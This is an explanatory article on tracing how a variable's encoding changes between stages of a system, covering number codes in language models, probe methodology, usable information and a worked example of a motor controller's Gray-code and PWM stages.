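# Tracing how a system's encoding of a variable changes between input and action

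## What it means to encode a variable in stages

Tracing an encoding means following one variable through a system from input to action and working out how the system represents it at each stage. The system can be an artificial neural network, a brain or an ordinary machine. In an old thermostat, for example, the temperature of the room bends a metal strip, which opens or closes a switch. The strip encodes the temperature as a curvature with many possible values, but the switch encodes only whether the room is above or below a set point.

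Neuroscientists call the study of such correspondences neural coding. In 1926 Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman hung weights from a muscle and found that heavier weights produced more electrical pulses in its sensory nerves. The corresponding field for artificial networks is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. A common tool is the probe, a simple model that learns to predict some property of the input from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that this work flourished from 2016 to 2019.

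A variable is a quantity that differs from one input to the next, such as a count, a sum or an angle. A stage is a point between input and output where an observer can record the system's state, such as a layer of a network, a brain area, a register in a processor or a moment in time. A code is the rule that relates a variable's values to the system's states at one stage, so the same variable can have a different code at the next stage. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about how a network represents something is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location, the feature and the dataset. For example, a code that researchers find in one layer for numbers below 100 may not exist in the next layer or for larger numbers.

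### Thirty-seven in five codes

Numbers are good examples because anyone can check their values and write out their possible codes. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used the number thirty-seven, which is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes a different fact about the number explicit. Physical systems can encode a variable in more ways than written notations can.

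The simplest code is a single magnitude, such as 3.7 volts on a wire or 37 pulses per second in a nerve. A larger magnitude represents more of the variable.

A system can also hold the digits of thirty-seven separately, with one part in the state for 3 and another in the state for 7. Or it can give each value its own unit. It then needs a hundred units to cover 0 to 99, and only one of them is on for thirty-seven.

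An encoding can use fewer units if their responses overlap. For example, one unit might respond most strongly to 0, another to 10, another to 20 and so on, with each response falling off from that preferred value along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The value 37 then produces responses of 0.96 in the unit for 40, 0.78 in the unit for 30, 0.43 in the unit for 50 and 0.24 in the unit for 20. The average of all the units' preferred values, weighted by their responses, is 37, even though no single unit stands for 37.

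The last code places numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock face. With a period of 10, a number *a* becomes a pair of coordinates:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{10}\right)$$

For 37, the angle is 252 degrees after three full turns, and the pair is (−0.31, −0.95). The numbers 7, 17 and 27 land on the same point as 37, so this circle gives only the last digit. A second circle with a period of 100 separates them, although neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the first. Such a sine and cosine pair is called a Fourier feature.

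Language models do use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models with six to eight billion parameters and found that a straight line plus circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 described the internal states for the numbers 0 to 99 well. They call this shape a generalised helix:

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\mathsf T}$$

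Here $h_a$ is the model's state for the number *a*, the $T$s are the four periods, and $C$ is a matrix, fitted to the data, that maps the nine terms into the model's much larger space. The helix worked better for addition than for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models may also represent numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

A smaller case shows how circles combine. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a network whose last layer places the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism. A circle with a period of 5 gives a pentagon on which digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, share a corner. Another term separates the odd digit from the even one in each pair.

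### Why a system changes codes

A system has reason to change codes between input and output because no single code is best for everything. Marr pointed out that every code makes some information explicit and pushes the rest into the background, where it may be hard to recover. For example, decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and the reverse is true of binary. The five codes above involve the same trade-off.

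| Code | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Single magnitude | Telling which of two numbers is larger; rough addition | Telling odd from even; telling 37 from 38 when there is noise |
| Separate digits | Exact addition, with carrying; reading the last digit | Anything that cuts across the digits, such as divisibility by 7 |
| One unit per value | Attaching any response at all to each value | Arithmetic; handling a value that never came up before |
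| Overlapping units | Smooth responses; tolerating the loss of a unit | Exact arithmetic |
| Angles on circles | Adding by rotation, with no carrying | Telling which of two numbers is larger |

Converting a variable from one encoding to another takes extra work, so a designer has to decide whether it is worthwhile. Marr gave the example of how computers represent numbers. Binary suits electronic circuits, but people type and read decimal. General-purpose computers convert to binary, do the arithmetic and convert back. Business computers and pocket calculators of the time mostly stayed in decimal, which avoided the conversion but made their circuits less efficient.

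Similar pressures may act on a trained network, even though no engineer designs it. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that language models add numbers on circles because this is more accurate than adding along a straight line, much as people add with digits rather than slide rules. Their preliminary tests suggest that one of the models, GPT-J, would make considerably more mistakes if it used the straight line, because the linear part of its number encoding is noisy.

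A system can also use two codes for different parts of one job. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on addition until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. Given 15 and 93, the model has to favour 108 over every other number. A wave with a period of 520 rises and falls so slowly that it can only favour numbers near 108 as a group. A wave with a period of 2 favours every even number equally. The sum of five such waves, long and short, peaks at 108 because the slow waves give the approximate size and the fast ones distinguish between nearby numbers.

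### How a transformer passes a number along

GPT-2, GPT-J and nearly all the other language models in this research are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How it splits numbers matters when looking for how it encodes them. Llama-3.1-8B has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, while Gemma-2-9B has one token per digit, so it must combine a 3 and a 7 to represent 37.

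Each token then receives a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, from a table that the model learned in training. This vector is the start of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Every token position has its own. The model's layers work on it in order, and each one reads from the stream and adds its result back in:

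$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

The left-hand side is the stream at token position *i* after layer *l*. The terms $a$ and $m$ are the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP.

Attention moves information between positions through several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. In GPT-J, it expands the stream's 4,096 numbers into 16,384 units, known as neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 4,096. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

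Because layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer writes stays there until another cancels it, so an old code can sit alongside a new one in a different subspace (set of directions). The individual entries of the vector have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, with matching rotations of the matrices that read and write it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions in the stream rather than a single entry that holds the number.

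In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, GPT-J adds two numbers in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers combine the two helices using the trigonometric identity for the cosine of a sum, but they could not isolate that computation in the model.

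### What later stages can and cannot gain

A limit from information theory applies to every chain of stages, whatever it consists of. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. If a stage computes its state from $X$ by some function $t$, then

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Under the data processing inequality, later stages can't recover information about a variable once the system's state has lost it. A whole number from 0 to 99, with all values equally likely, carries 6.6 bits. If a system's entire state at some stage is a position on a circle with period 10, half of that information is lost, and no later stage can tell from a position of 252 degrees whether the number was 7 or 37.

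The inequality applies to the complete state at a stage, which is easy to forget with transformers because people usually record only one token position. A single position can gain information because attention heads bring it in from other positions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes for the sine and cosine of a sum on the final token position of a Llama model. The probes began to score well at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 around layer 15, where the model passes the two numbers to that position. The complete state already contained both numbers before that layer, at their own token positions.

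Even with the complete state, a simple probe often does better at a later stage than at an earlier one. Suppose a stage encodes the numbers 0 to 99 as a single magnitude. A linear probe, which can only multiply the magnitude by a weight and add a constant, predicts whether the number is odd with an R² of at most 0.0003, where R² is the share of the variance that the prediction accounts for. If the next stage computes the cosine for period 2, which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, the same kind of probe reaches an R² of 1. The probe does better even though both stages contain the same one bit of information about oddness.

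Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure for this difference. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. By Shannon's measure it contains everything about the enemy's plans that the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but to a reader without the key it is worth next to nothing. So they fix in advance a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer may use, and ask how far the best member of that family can get:

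$$S(X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\left[-\log f(Y \mid X)\right], \qquad \text{usable information} = S(\varnothing) - S(X)$$

Here $f(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that a predictor gives to the true value $Y$ after seeing $X$, and $S(X)$ is the lowest average surprise at that value that any allowed predictor can achieve. Usable information is how much seeing $X$ lowers this surprise compared with seeing nothing ($\varnothing$). If the family of allowed predictors contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with a fixed spread of error, usable information equals R² times the variance of $Y$. A linear probe's R² therefore measures usable information for an observer who can only take weighted sums.

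Usable information can grow from stage to stage. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality, which is a little misleading because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon mutual information and still holds for it. *Data Checklist* (2024) words this better, saying that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

### Present, decodable, used

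"The network encodes the count at layer 12" can mean three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) formally defines each.

In the weakest sense, a state encodes a variable if it contains information about it, meaning that the mutual information between the two is above zero. This is usually easy to establish. For example, the pixels of a photograph already contain the number of objects in it. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the same point about language models. If the model is deterministic, the input fixes all the later states, so they can only reorganise knowledge that was already there.

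A variable is decodable if some probe from a stated family can predict it to within a stated error, so whether it is decodable can depend on the family. A state can contain information about a variable without the variable being decodable, even by unlimited probes. Su and Zhang prove this with a state that keeps only the square of a variable whose positive and negative values are equally likely. The square gives the variable's size, but no probe can use it to predict the variable with a smaller squared error than always guessing zero.

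A regular pattern in a network's states does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the variable. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text and examined the vectors each learned for the numbers 0 to 999. Both sets of vectors showed clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10. Yet on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and stayed at chance on the LSTM. The LSTM's vectors for each last digit had a distinct average, but they varied so widely around it that the groups overlapped. A lookup table could still match each LSTM vector to the correct last digit, as long as no two numbers had the same vector.

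A variable is causally used at a stage if changing its encoded value there changes the output as the new value predicts. Su and Zhang's definition is looser. It requires only that some change in the variable make some difference to the output, and it does not tie that difference to a stage. Under either definition, a variable can be decodable without being causally used. In Su and Zhang's counterexample, the state holds two unrelated numbers, and the output depends only on the sign of the second. A probe can decode the first number perfectly, but changing that number has no effect on the output.

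*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same mismatch, in both directions, in trained image models that count objects. At the last layer, some tokens carried a readable count that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing similar tokens flipped the answer even though probes could read little from them.

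## A worked example with a knob that sets a motor's speed

It is hard to tell whether a method has found the right code in a trained network, because nobody chose the code or can look it up. A small machine is easier to check. Suppose a knob with positions numbered 0 to 1023 sets the speed of an electric motor. A sensor on the knob's shaft, called a rotary encoder, outputs the position as ten bits. A controller converts these to ordinary binary and then to a train of on-off pulses that drives the motor. It also copies the binary number to a register, a small piece of memory, that feeds a display.

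Such parts are easy to buy. Heidenhain's *ROC 410* is an encoder that divides a turn into 1,024 steps and outputs the step in Gray code. Rockwell Automation's *845G Size 25 Single-Turn Absolute Encoders* include a similar model, and Rockwell also sells a version that outputs binary, so buyers can choose the code. Logos Foundation's *motor control* describes a circuit in which a knob sets the pulses without feedback from the motor. This works because the motor's speed rises predictably with the voltage across it.

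### From Gray code to binary

Gray code orders bit patterns so that neighbouring numbers differ in only one bit. *Pulse code communication* (Gray, 1953), a patent that Bell Telephone Laboratories filed in 1947, introduced it to fix a fault in a device that turned speech into binary pulses. The device swept an electron beam along one row of holes in a mask, and each row encoded a number. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so a beam that strayed from one row to the next could produce a number far from both.

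A knob has the same problem, because its ten contacts never switch at exactly the same moment. Between positions 511 and 512 all ten binary bits change, and a reading taken during the change could be any number from 0 to 1023. In Gray code only one bit changes there, so the reading is either 511 or 512.

Gray built the code by reflection. The construction starts with the list 0, 1, followed by its mirror image, 1, 0. Putting a 0 in front of the original entries and a 1 in front of the mirrored ones gives 00, 01, 11, 10. Each repetition doubles the list and adds a bit to each entry, so ten bits cover all 1,024 positions. In the finished list, positions *n* and 1023 − *n* differ only in the leftmost, or top, bit.

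To convert Gray code to binary, the controller reads the bits from left to right and keeps a running bit that starts at 0. Each 1 in the Gray code flips the running bit, each 0 leaves it alone, and the controller writes down the result after every step. For position 300:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Binary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

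The binary number is 256 + 32 + 8 + 4 = 300. If $g_9$ is the top Gray bit and $g_0$ the lowest, binary bit $b_j$ is

$$b_j = g_9 \oplus g_8 \oplus \dots \oplus g_j$$

Here ⊕ is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The lowest binary bit, which separates odd positions from even ones, depends on all ten Gray bits. If only nine of them are known, the lowest binary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

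### From binary to a duty cycle

The controller can only switch the motor fully on or fully off, so it sets the speed by switching quickly and varying how long each pulse lasts. The share of each cycle for which the motor is on is the duty cycle. Microchip's *21.9.3 Fast PWM Mode*, part of a chip maker's documentation, explains how a controller can produce it. A counter runs from 0 to 1023 and starts again. The output switches on when the counter restarts and off when the counter matches a stored number. A stored number *n* therefore keeps the motor on for *n* + 1 of the 1,024 ticks:

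$$d(n) = \frac{n+1}{1024}, \qquad d(300) = \frac{301}{1024} \approx 29.4\%$$

With a clock that ticks 16 million times a second, a cycle lasts 64 microseconds and the motor is on for about 19 of them. According to Microchip's *2.1 PWM Applications*, the motor's physical properties average the pulses. With a 12-volt supply, the motor runs roughly as if it had a steady 3.5 volts.

### What a linear probe finds

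Suppose an observer records each stage many times, with all 1,024 positions equally likely, and trains a linear probe to predict the position.

| State recorded | At position 300 | R² of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 0110111010 | 0.75 |
| Controller's binary number | 0100101100 | 1 |
| Display register | 0100101100 | 1 |
| Motor signal at one random moment | on or off | 1/3 |
| Motor signal averaged over a full cycle | 0.294 | near 1 |

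The average position is 511.5 and the variance is (1024² − 1)/12 = 87,381.25.

**Binary.** The position is a weighted sum of the bits, with weights 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1. A linear probe can learn those weights, so its R² is 1. The bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a bit with weight *w* contributes *w*²/4 to the variance. The top bit contributes 65,536, or 75% of the total. Each lower bit contributes a quarter as much as the bit above it, so the second contributes 18.75%.

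**Gray.** Each of the 1,024 patterns occurs once, so the Gray bits are also independent, and the probe's R² is the sum of the R² values it could get from each bit alone. The top Gray bit equals the top binary bit and gives the same 0.75. The other nine add nothing, because positions *n* and 1023 − *n* share the same nine lower bits and always average 511.5. The best linear probe therefore predicts 255.5 for every position in the lower half of the range, including 300, and 767.5 for every position in the upper half.

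The nine lower bits contain information about the position only in combination with the bits to their left. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) gives the simplest case, a memory that stores only the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits. This memory contains one bit of information about the pair and none about either bit alone.

Gray also found a way to calculate a number directly from its code. Each 1 gets a weight one less than a power of two, and the signs alternate from left to right. For 300, this gives

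$$511 - 255 + 63 - 31 + 15 - 3 = 300$$

A linear probe cannot use this rule because it gives each bit a fixed weight, while the rule requires the sign of a bit's weight to depend on how many 1s come before it.

A probe that can also use products of two bits can compute the second binary bit as $g_9 + g_8 - 2g_9g_8$, which raises R² to 0.9375. Adding products of three bits raises it to 0.984, and allowing products of up to ten bits raises it to 1. The conversion from Gray to binary is reversible, so both stages contain the same 10 bits of information. By the data processing inequality, the conversion can't add information, so the rise from 0.75 to 1 comes from the limits of the linear probe.

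Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that choosing a family of probes amounts to hypothesizing about the form of the code. A linear probe on the encoder's output tests whether the position is a weighted sum of the bits, and an R² of 0.75 shows that it isn't.

Which stage ranks higher also depends on the variable. Suppose the observer wants to know only whether the knob is in the middle half of its range, from 256 to 767. The second Gray bit is 1 for exactly those positions, so a linear probe on the Gray bits has an R² of 1. In binary, the same fact is the exclusive-or of the top two bits, so a linear probe has an R² of 0.

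Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or the opponent reached 99%. A piece's colour is the exclusive-or of whose piece it is and which colour moves next, so a network can make either colour or ownership easy for a linear probe to read and leave the other hard.

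**The motor signal.** At a random moment in the cycle, the motor is on with probability (*n* + 1)/1024, so high positions are more common when it is on. The average position is 682 when the motor is on and about 341 when it is off. The probe predicts these two averages. Each is about 170.7 from the overall average, and the square of that distance is a third of 87,381.25, the variance of the position, so R² is 1/3.

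A more flexible probe can't improve on this, because any function of a single on-off reading has only two possible values and a linear probe can already produce any two. The recording limits the result because it contains only about 0.28 bits of the position's 10.

More readings help. For a given duty cycle *d*, the average of *k* readings at independent random moments has variance *d*(1 − *d*)/*k*. The average of *d*(1 − *d*) over all positions is 1/6, and the variance of *d* itself is 1/12, so

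$$R^2 = \frac{1/12}{1/12 + 1/(6k)} = \frac{k}{k+2}$$

Ten readings give 0.83 and a hundred give 0.98. Averaging over a full cycle removes the randomness and gives the duty cycle, from which a linear probe can predict the position exactly. Electrical noise would keep a real measurement slightly below 1.

The timing of a single reading matters too. If the observer always reads the signal when the counter is at 512, the motor is on for positions 512 and above and off for the rest. The reading then equals the top bit, with an R² of 0.75.

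### Changing the bits

So far the observer has only recorded the machine. Suppose the observer now leaves the knob at 300, flips the top bit at one stage and measures the motor's speed.

Flipping the first bit of the encoder's output changes it from 0110111010 to 1110111010. The controller converts this to 1011010011, which is 723, and the duty cycle rises from 29% to 71%. Flipping the first bit of the controller's binary number changes it from 0100101100 to 1100101100, which is 812, and the duty cycle rises to 79%. The observer can therefore distinguish the two codes by watching only the motor.

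Flipping the top Gray bit changes *n* to 1023 − *n*, so turning the knob up then slows the motor down. Flipping the top binary bit adds or subtracts 512, so a small turn up still speeds the motor up, except at the step from 511 to 512.

Some knob positions distinguish the two encodings better than others. At 255, the Gray flip gives 768 and the binary flip gives 767, so the duty cycles differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. At 0, the Gray flip gives 1023, which is full speed, and the binary flip gives 512, which is about half speed.

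A linear probe's weights can be a poor guide to what the machine uses. The probe gives the second Gray bit a weight of zero, yet flipping that bit at position 300 changes the number to 211 and cuts the duty cycle to 21%. The same flip at position 211 changes the number to 300. The increases and decreases cancel over all positions, so an observer who looked only at the average change in speed would also miss the bit's effect.

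The display register gives the opposite result. A linear probe reads the position from it perfectly, but if the observer overwrites it with zeros, the display shows 0 and the motor keeps running at 29%. No probe could have predicted this, because the register and the number that drives the motor contain the same bits for every position. The register does affect the display, so whether it is causally used depends on which output the observer means. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports a similar result in image models, where counts were still readable but no longer affected the answer.

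That study also warns that changing a state can mislead if nobody checks what information the state carries. For example, the counter that times the pulses runs from 0 to 1023 whatever the position of the knob, so its value contains no information about that position. But if the observer stops the counter partway through a pulse, the motor stays fully on. The top-bit flips are better evidence about the code because the observer can calculate in advance what speed each should produce.

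Even then, the observer has to wait for the effect to appear. In the controller that Microchip describes, a new number stays in a buffer until the counter reaches the end of its cycle. An observer who measured the motor signal before then would wrongly conclude that the change had no effect.

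## Choosing the variable, the stages and the test inputs

A trained network has no wiring diagram like the motor's, so before training any probe, a researcher has to guess which variables the network computes and where it encodes them, and then find inputs that could prove the guess wrong.

### Checking that the system can do the task

If a system fails at a task, a probe's failure to find the variables for that task means little. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line of text. They wrapped prose at 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters and confirmed that, by the third line, the model predicted the line breaks correctly at every width.

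This check is needed whatever the model's size. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking study on openly available models and found that size alone did not determine which of them could do the task.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose models to suit the difficulty of the problem. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a question about what one box contains. Two smaller models handled a single change reasonably well, so the researchers used them for texts with one change. For texts with several changes in a row, they used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

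### Writing down rival algorithms

Most tasks can be done in several ways, each requiring different intermediate quantities. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track three or five objects through up to 100 shuffles. They wrote down four possible algorithms and worked out what results linear probes would give if a model used each one.

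One of their variables is parity. Any shuffle is equivalent to a series of two-object swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

| Algorithm | Computed on the way | Probe for the final order | Probe for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The order after each shuffle, one shuffle per layer | Accuracy rises in a straight line with depth | Rises in a straight line or stays flat |
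| Parallel | Totals over all the shuffles at once | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Perfect after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | The combined effect of 2, then 4, then 8 neighbouring shuffles | Accuracy rises exponentially with depth | Rises exponentially, if parity is readable at all |
| Parity-associative | Parity first, then the rest in doubling groups | Accuracy rises exponentially with depth | Perfect after a fixed number of layers |

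The associative algorithm needs only seven layers for 100 shuffles, because 2⁷ is 128, while the sequential one needs about a hundred. A probe for the final order cannot distinguish the associative algorithm from the parity-associative one, but a probe for parity can, even though the task does not require the models to output parity.

Li and colleagues found that some models matched the associative pattern and others the parity-associative one, with no evidence for the other two. Replacing parts of the models' states sorted the models into the same two groups, as did their mistakes on long sequences. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the order wrong, while associative models began to get both wrong at the same length.

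Models have sometimes learned different algorithms when only the order of their training data differed, so a trace of one network may not hold for another with the same design. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, likewise found two quite different mechanisms in small transformers that count how often each item occurs in a list.

A match with a predicted pattern is weaker evidence for a mechanism than a mismatch is against it. Li and colleagues describe their patterns as necessary but not sufficient, since a real model may use a different mechanism that produces the same pattern.

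Tang and colleagues tested whether a model doing the box task updates a record of all seven boxes as it reads, or gathers only the information it needs after reading the question. They trained probes on the last token before the answer. For objects that the text mentioned, probes that predicted which box held each object were less than 30% accurate (chance is about 12%), while probes that predicted whether an object was in the queried box were nearly 90% accurate (chance is about 50%). These results favour the second possibility, although the model might still keep a record that a linear probe reads poorly, as with the motor's Gray code.

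### When one variable stands in for another

A probe can succeed on a variable that the state does not hold, because the state holds something correlated with it. Suppose a network adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, which are independent and each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. Suppose also that its state at some stage holds only the sum. The best prediction of *a* is then half the sum. If both numbers have variance σ², a linear probe for *a* has

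$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,\,a+b)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(a)\,\operatorname{Var}(a+b)} = \frac{(\sigma^2)^2}{\sigma^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The state can't distinguish 37 + 20 from 20 + 37, even though an R² of 0.5 makes it look like a noisy encoding of *a*. If *a* and *b* have a correlation of ρ in the test inputs, R² becomes (1 + ρ)/2. At a correlation of 0.8, R² is 0.9, and most researchers would conclude that the state encodes *a*.

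It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the system has computed a variable when it has not. For example, a linear probe for the sum of *a* and *b* reaches an R² of 1 on a state that holds them separately, before any addition, because the probe can do the addition itself.

The simplest way to improve the test inputs is to pair every value of *a* with every value of *b*, which makes ρ zero. The next step is to probe for variables for which the rival accounts predict different results. For example, a linear probe for the difference *a* − *b* has an R² of 0 if the state holds only the sum and 1 if it holds both numbers. Another option is to use only pairs that add up to 99. A state that holds only the sum is then the same for every input, so the R² of the probe for *a* drops to 0.

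The last digit of the sum is a better target than the sum itself for testing whether the network has done the addition. When all pairs are equally common, neither *a* nor *b* alone gives any information about that digit, so a weighted sum of something computed from *a* and something computed from *b* can't predict it. If a linear probe can predict the digit, some earlier stage must have combined the two numbers.

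**Baselines from the raw inputs.** Researchers can also train the same kind of probe on the raw inputs and count only the accuracy that the network's states add. For example, a probe that reads parts of speech from a language model may only be recognising words, since many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear classifier got 63% of parts of speech right from fixed word vectors, which contain no information about the sentence. An untrained copy of the network is another possible baseline.

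Tang and colleagues used a baseline of this sort when they trained probes to detect whether the text had mentioned an object at all. These probes did well, so the model's last state held some information about all the objects, but that information was not organised by box. A box held at most three of the 100 possible objects, so a probe that always answered "absent" would be right at least 97% of the time. The researchers therefore also scored the probes on mentioned objects alone.

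An **encoding probe** reverses the usual direction of probing by predicting the activations from several variables at once, as neuroscientists often do with brain recordings. Shen and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict the activations of the speech model wav2vec2 from the acoustics, speech sounds, speaker identity, syntax and words at each moment of recorded speech. They then removed one group of features at a time, refitted the regression and measured how much less of the variance it explained.

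The two kinds of probe gave different results. At the best layer for each, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But removing the speaker's identity from the encoding probe reduced its performance less than removing the acoustics or the speech sounds. In a version of the model tuned to recognise speakers, the last few layers encoded almost only the speaker. Ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from those layers with better than baseline accuracy, but the sounds explained hardly any of the variance.

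Shen and colleagues also found that removing either syntax or words made the predictions worse, both in wav2vec2 and in the text model BERT. The models' encoding of syntax is therefore at least partly separate from their encoding of words, at least as far as fixed word vectors can capture words.

The size of a feature group affects its score. Shen and colleagues described words with 100 numbers and acoustics with 25. When they compressed the word features to 25 numbers, the words' contribution fell to about 57% of its original value. They consider it safer to compare one group across models than different groups within a model.

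Encoding probes can also mislead when one variable is an exact combination of others. If the regression includes *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, removing any one of them doesn't change how well it predicts the activations, because the other two determine the one removed. Including only *a* and *b* is more informative, because their weights point in the same direction if the state holds only the sum and in different directions if it holds the two numbers separately.

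### Choosing where to record

In a transformer, a researcher can record the whole residual stream after a layer or only what a single attention head or MLP adds to it. Either way, the researcher must also choose a token position.

In systems that work in repeated steps, each stage also has a time step. Diffusion models, for example, turn noise into a picture over several steps. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced influences inside three diffusion models and found that influence moved from the part that handles the text prompt to the part that handles the image as generation went on, so a recording from one step could miss that change.

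*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways of picking a layer. Many researchers take one from the middle, where probes often do best. Others sweep, training a probe on every layer and sometimes every position, which means 2,400 probes for 24 layers and 100 positions. Common choices of position are the last token of the input, the last token of a relevant name and the punctuation at the end of a sentence.

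Dimofte and colleagues looked for a way to predict, without training probes, where a property is decodable. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer on average. The lens uses this estimate to turn an activation into probabilities for words. The "loudness" of a topic is the logarithm of the total probability the lens gives to words about it.

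The experiments used two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which reasoned in writing about how to reach a goal on a grid. The probes predicted which of four directions the model would choose if it had to stop reasoning at a given token, so chance accuracy was 25%.

Loudness helped little in picking a layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, it peaked at layer 15, where a linear probe was 80.0% accurate. Probe accuracy was highest at layer 17 (81.8%) and barely changed between layers 11 and 20. Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that using loudness did not clearly beat choosing a middle layer.

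The choice of token positions mattered more. At every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, probes on the loudest tokens were 12 to 16 percentage points more accurate than probes on random tokens. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers removed all direction words and the two tokens on either side of each, so the loud tokens were not just words such as "left". Loudness for words about the grid's contents did not predict where direction was decodable.

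The evidence comes from one kind of puzzle and one property. A second property, the contents of the grid's squares, was so hard to decode anywhere that it could not be used to test the method. The researchers also probed for whether the goal lay to the left or right, but the goal's side is correlated with the model's next move, so the probe may have detected either. Measuring loudness also requires a list of words for the variable, which is easy to write for directions but hard for something like the cosine of a sum.

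### Starting without a hypothesis

Sometimes a researcher has no good guess about which variables the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and made little progress because they had chosen quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. They then turned to dictionary features.

A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called features, without labels and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers name a feature, for example "words that start with S", after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. A transcoder uses similar features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it describes a computation as well as a state. A cross-layer transcoder's features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers.

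*Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders and calls the result a replacement model. It uses the replacement model to draw an attribution graph for one prompt, which shows the active features and how much each contributes to later features and to the answer. The graph can suggest which variables the original model computes and in what order.

The features have known faults, which Barez and colleagues review:

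- In a poorly tuned dictionary, 10 to 50% of the features may never or almost never activate.
- Training again from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the features.
- A specific feature can take over from a general one. The feature for words that start with S may stay off for "short" because a feature for that word is on instead.
- A larger dictionary may split one feature into several. A single number can then appear as many features, each active over part of its range.

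Attribution graphs have these faults and others. They take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attended where it did. They also need error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Barez and colleagues report that without these terms, the replacement for an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on only about half of the prompts. Training the transcoders also takes a lot of compute, about 3,844 GPU-hours for Gemma-2-9B.

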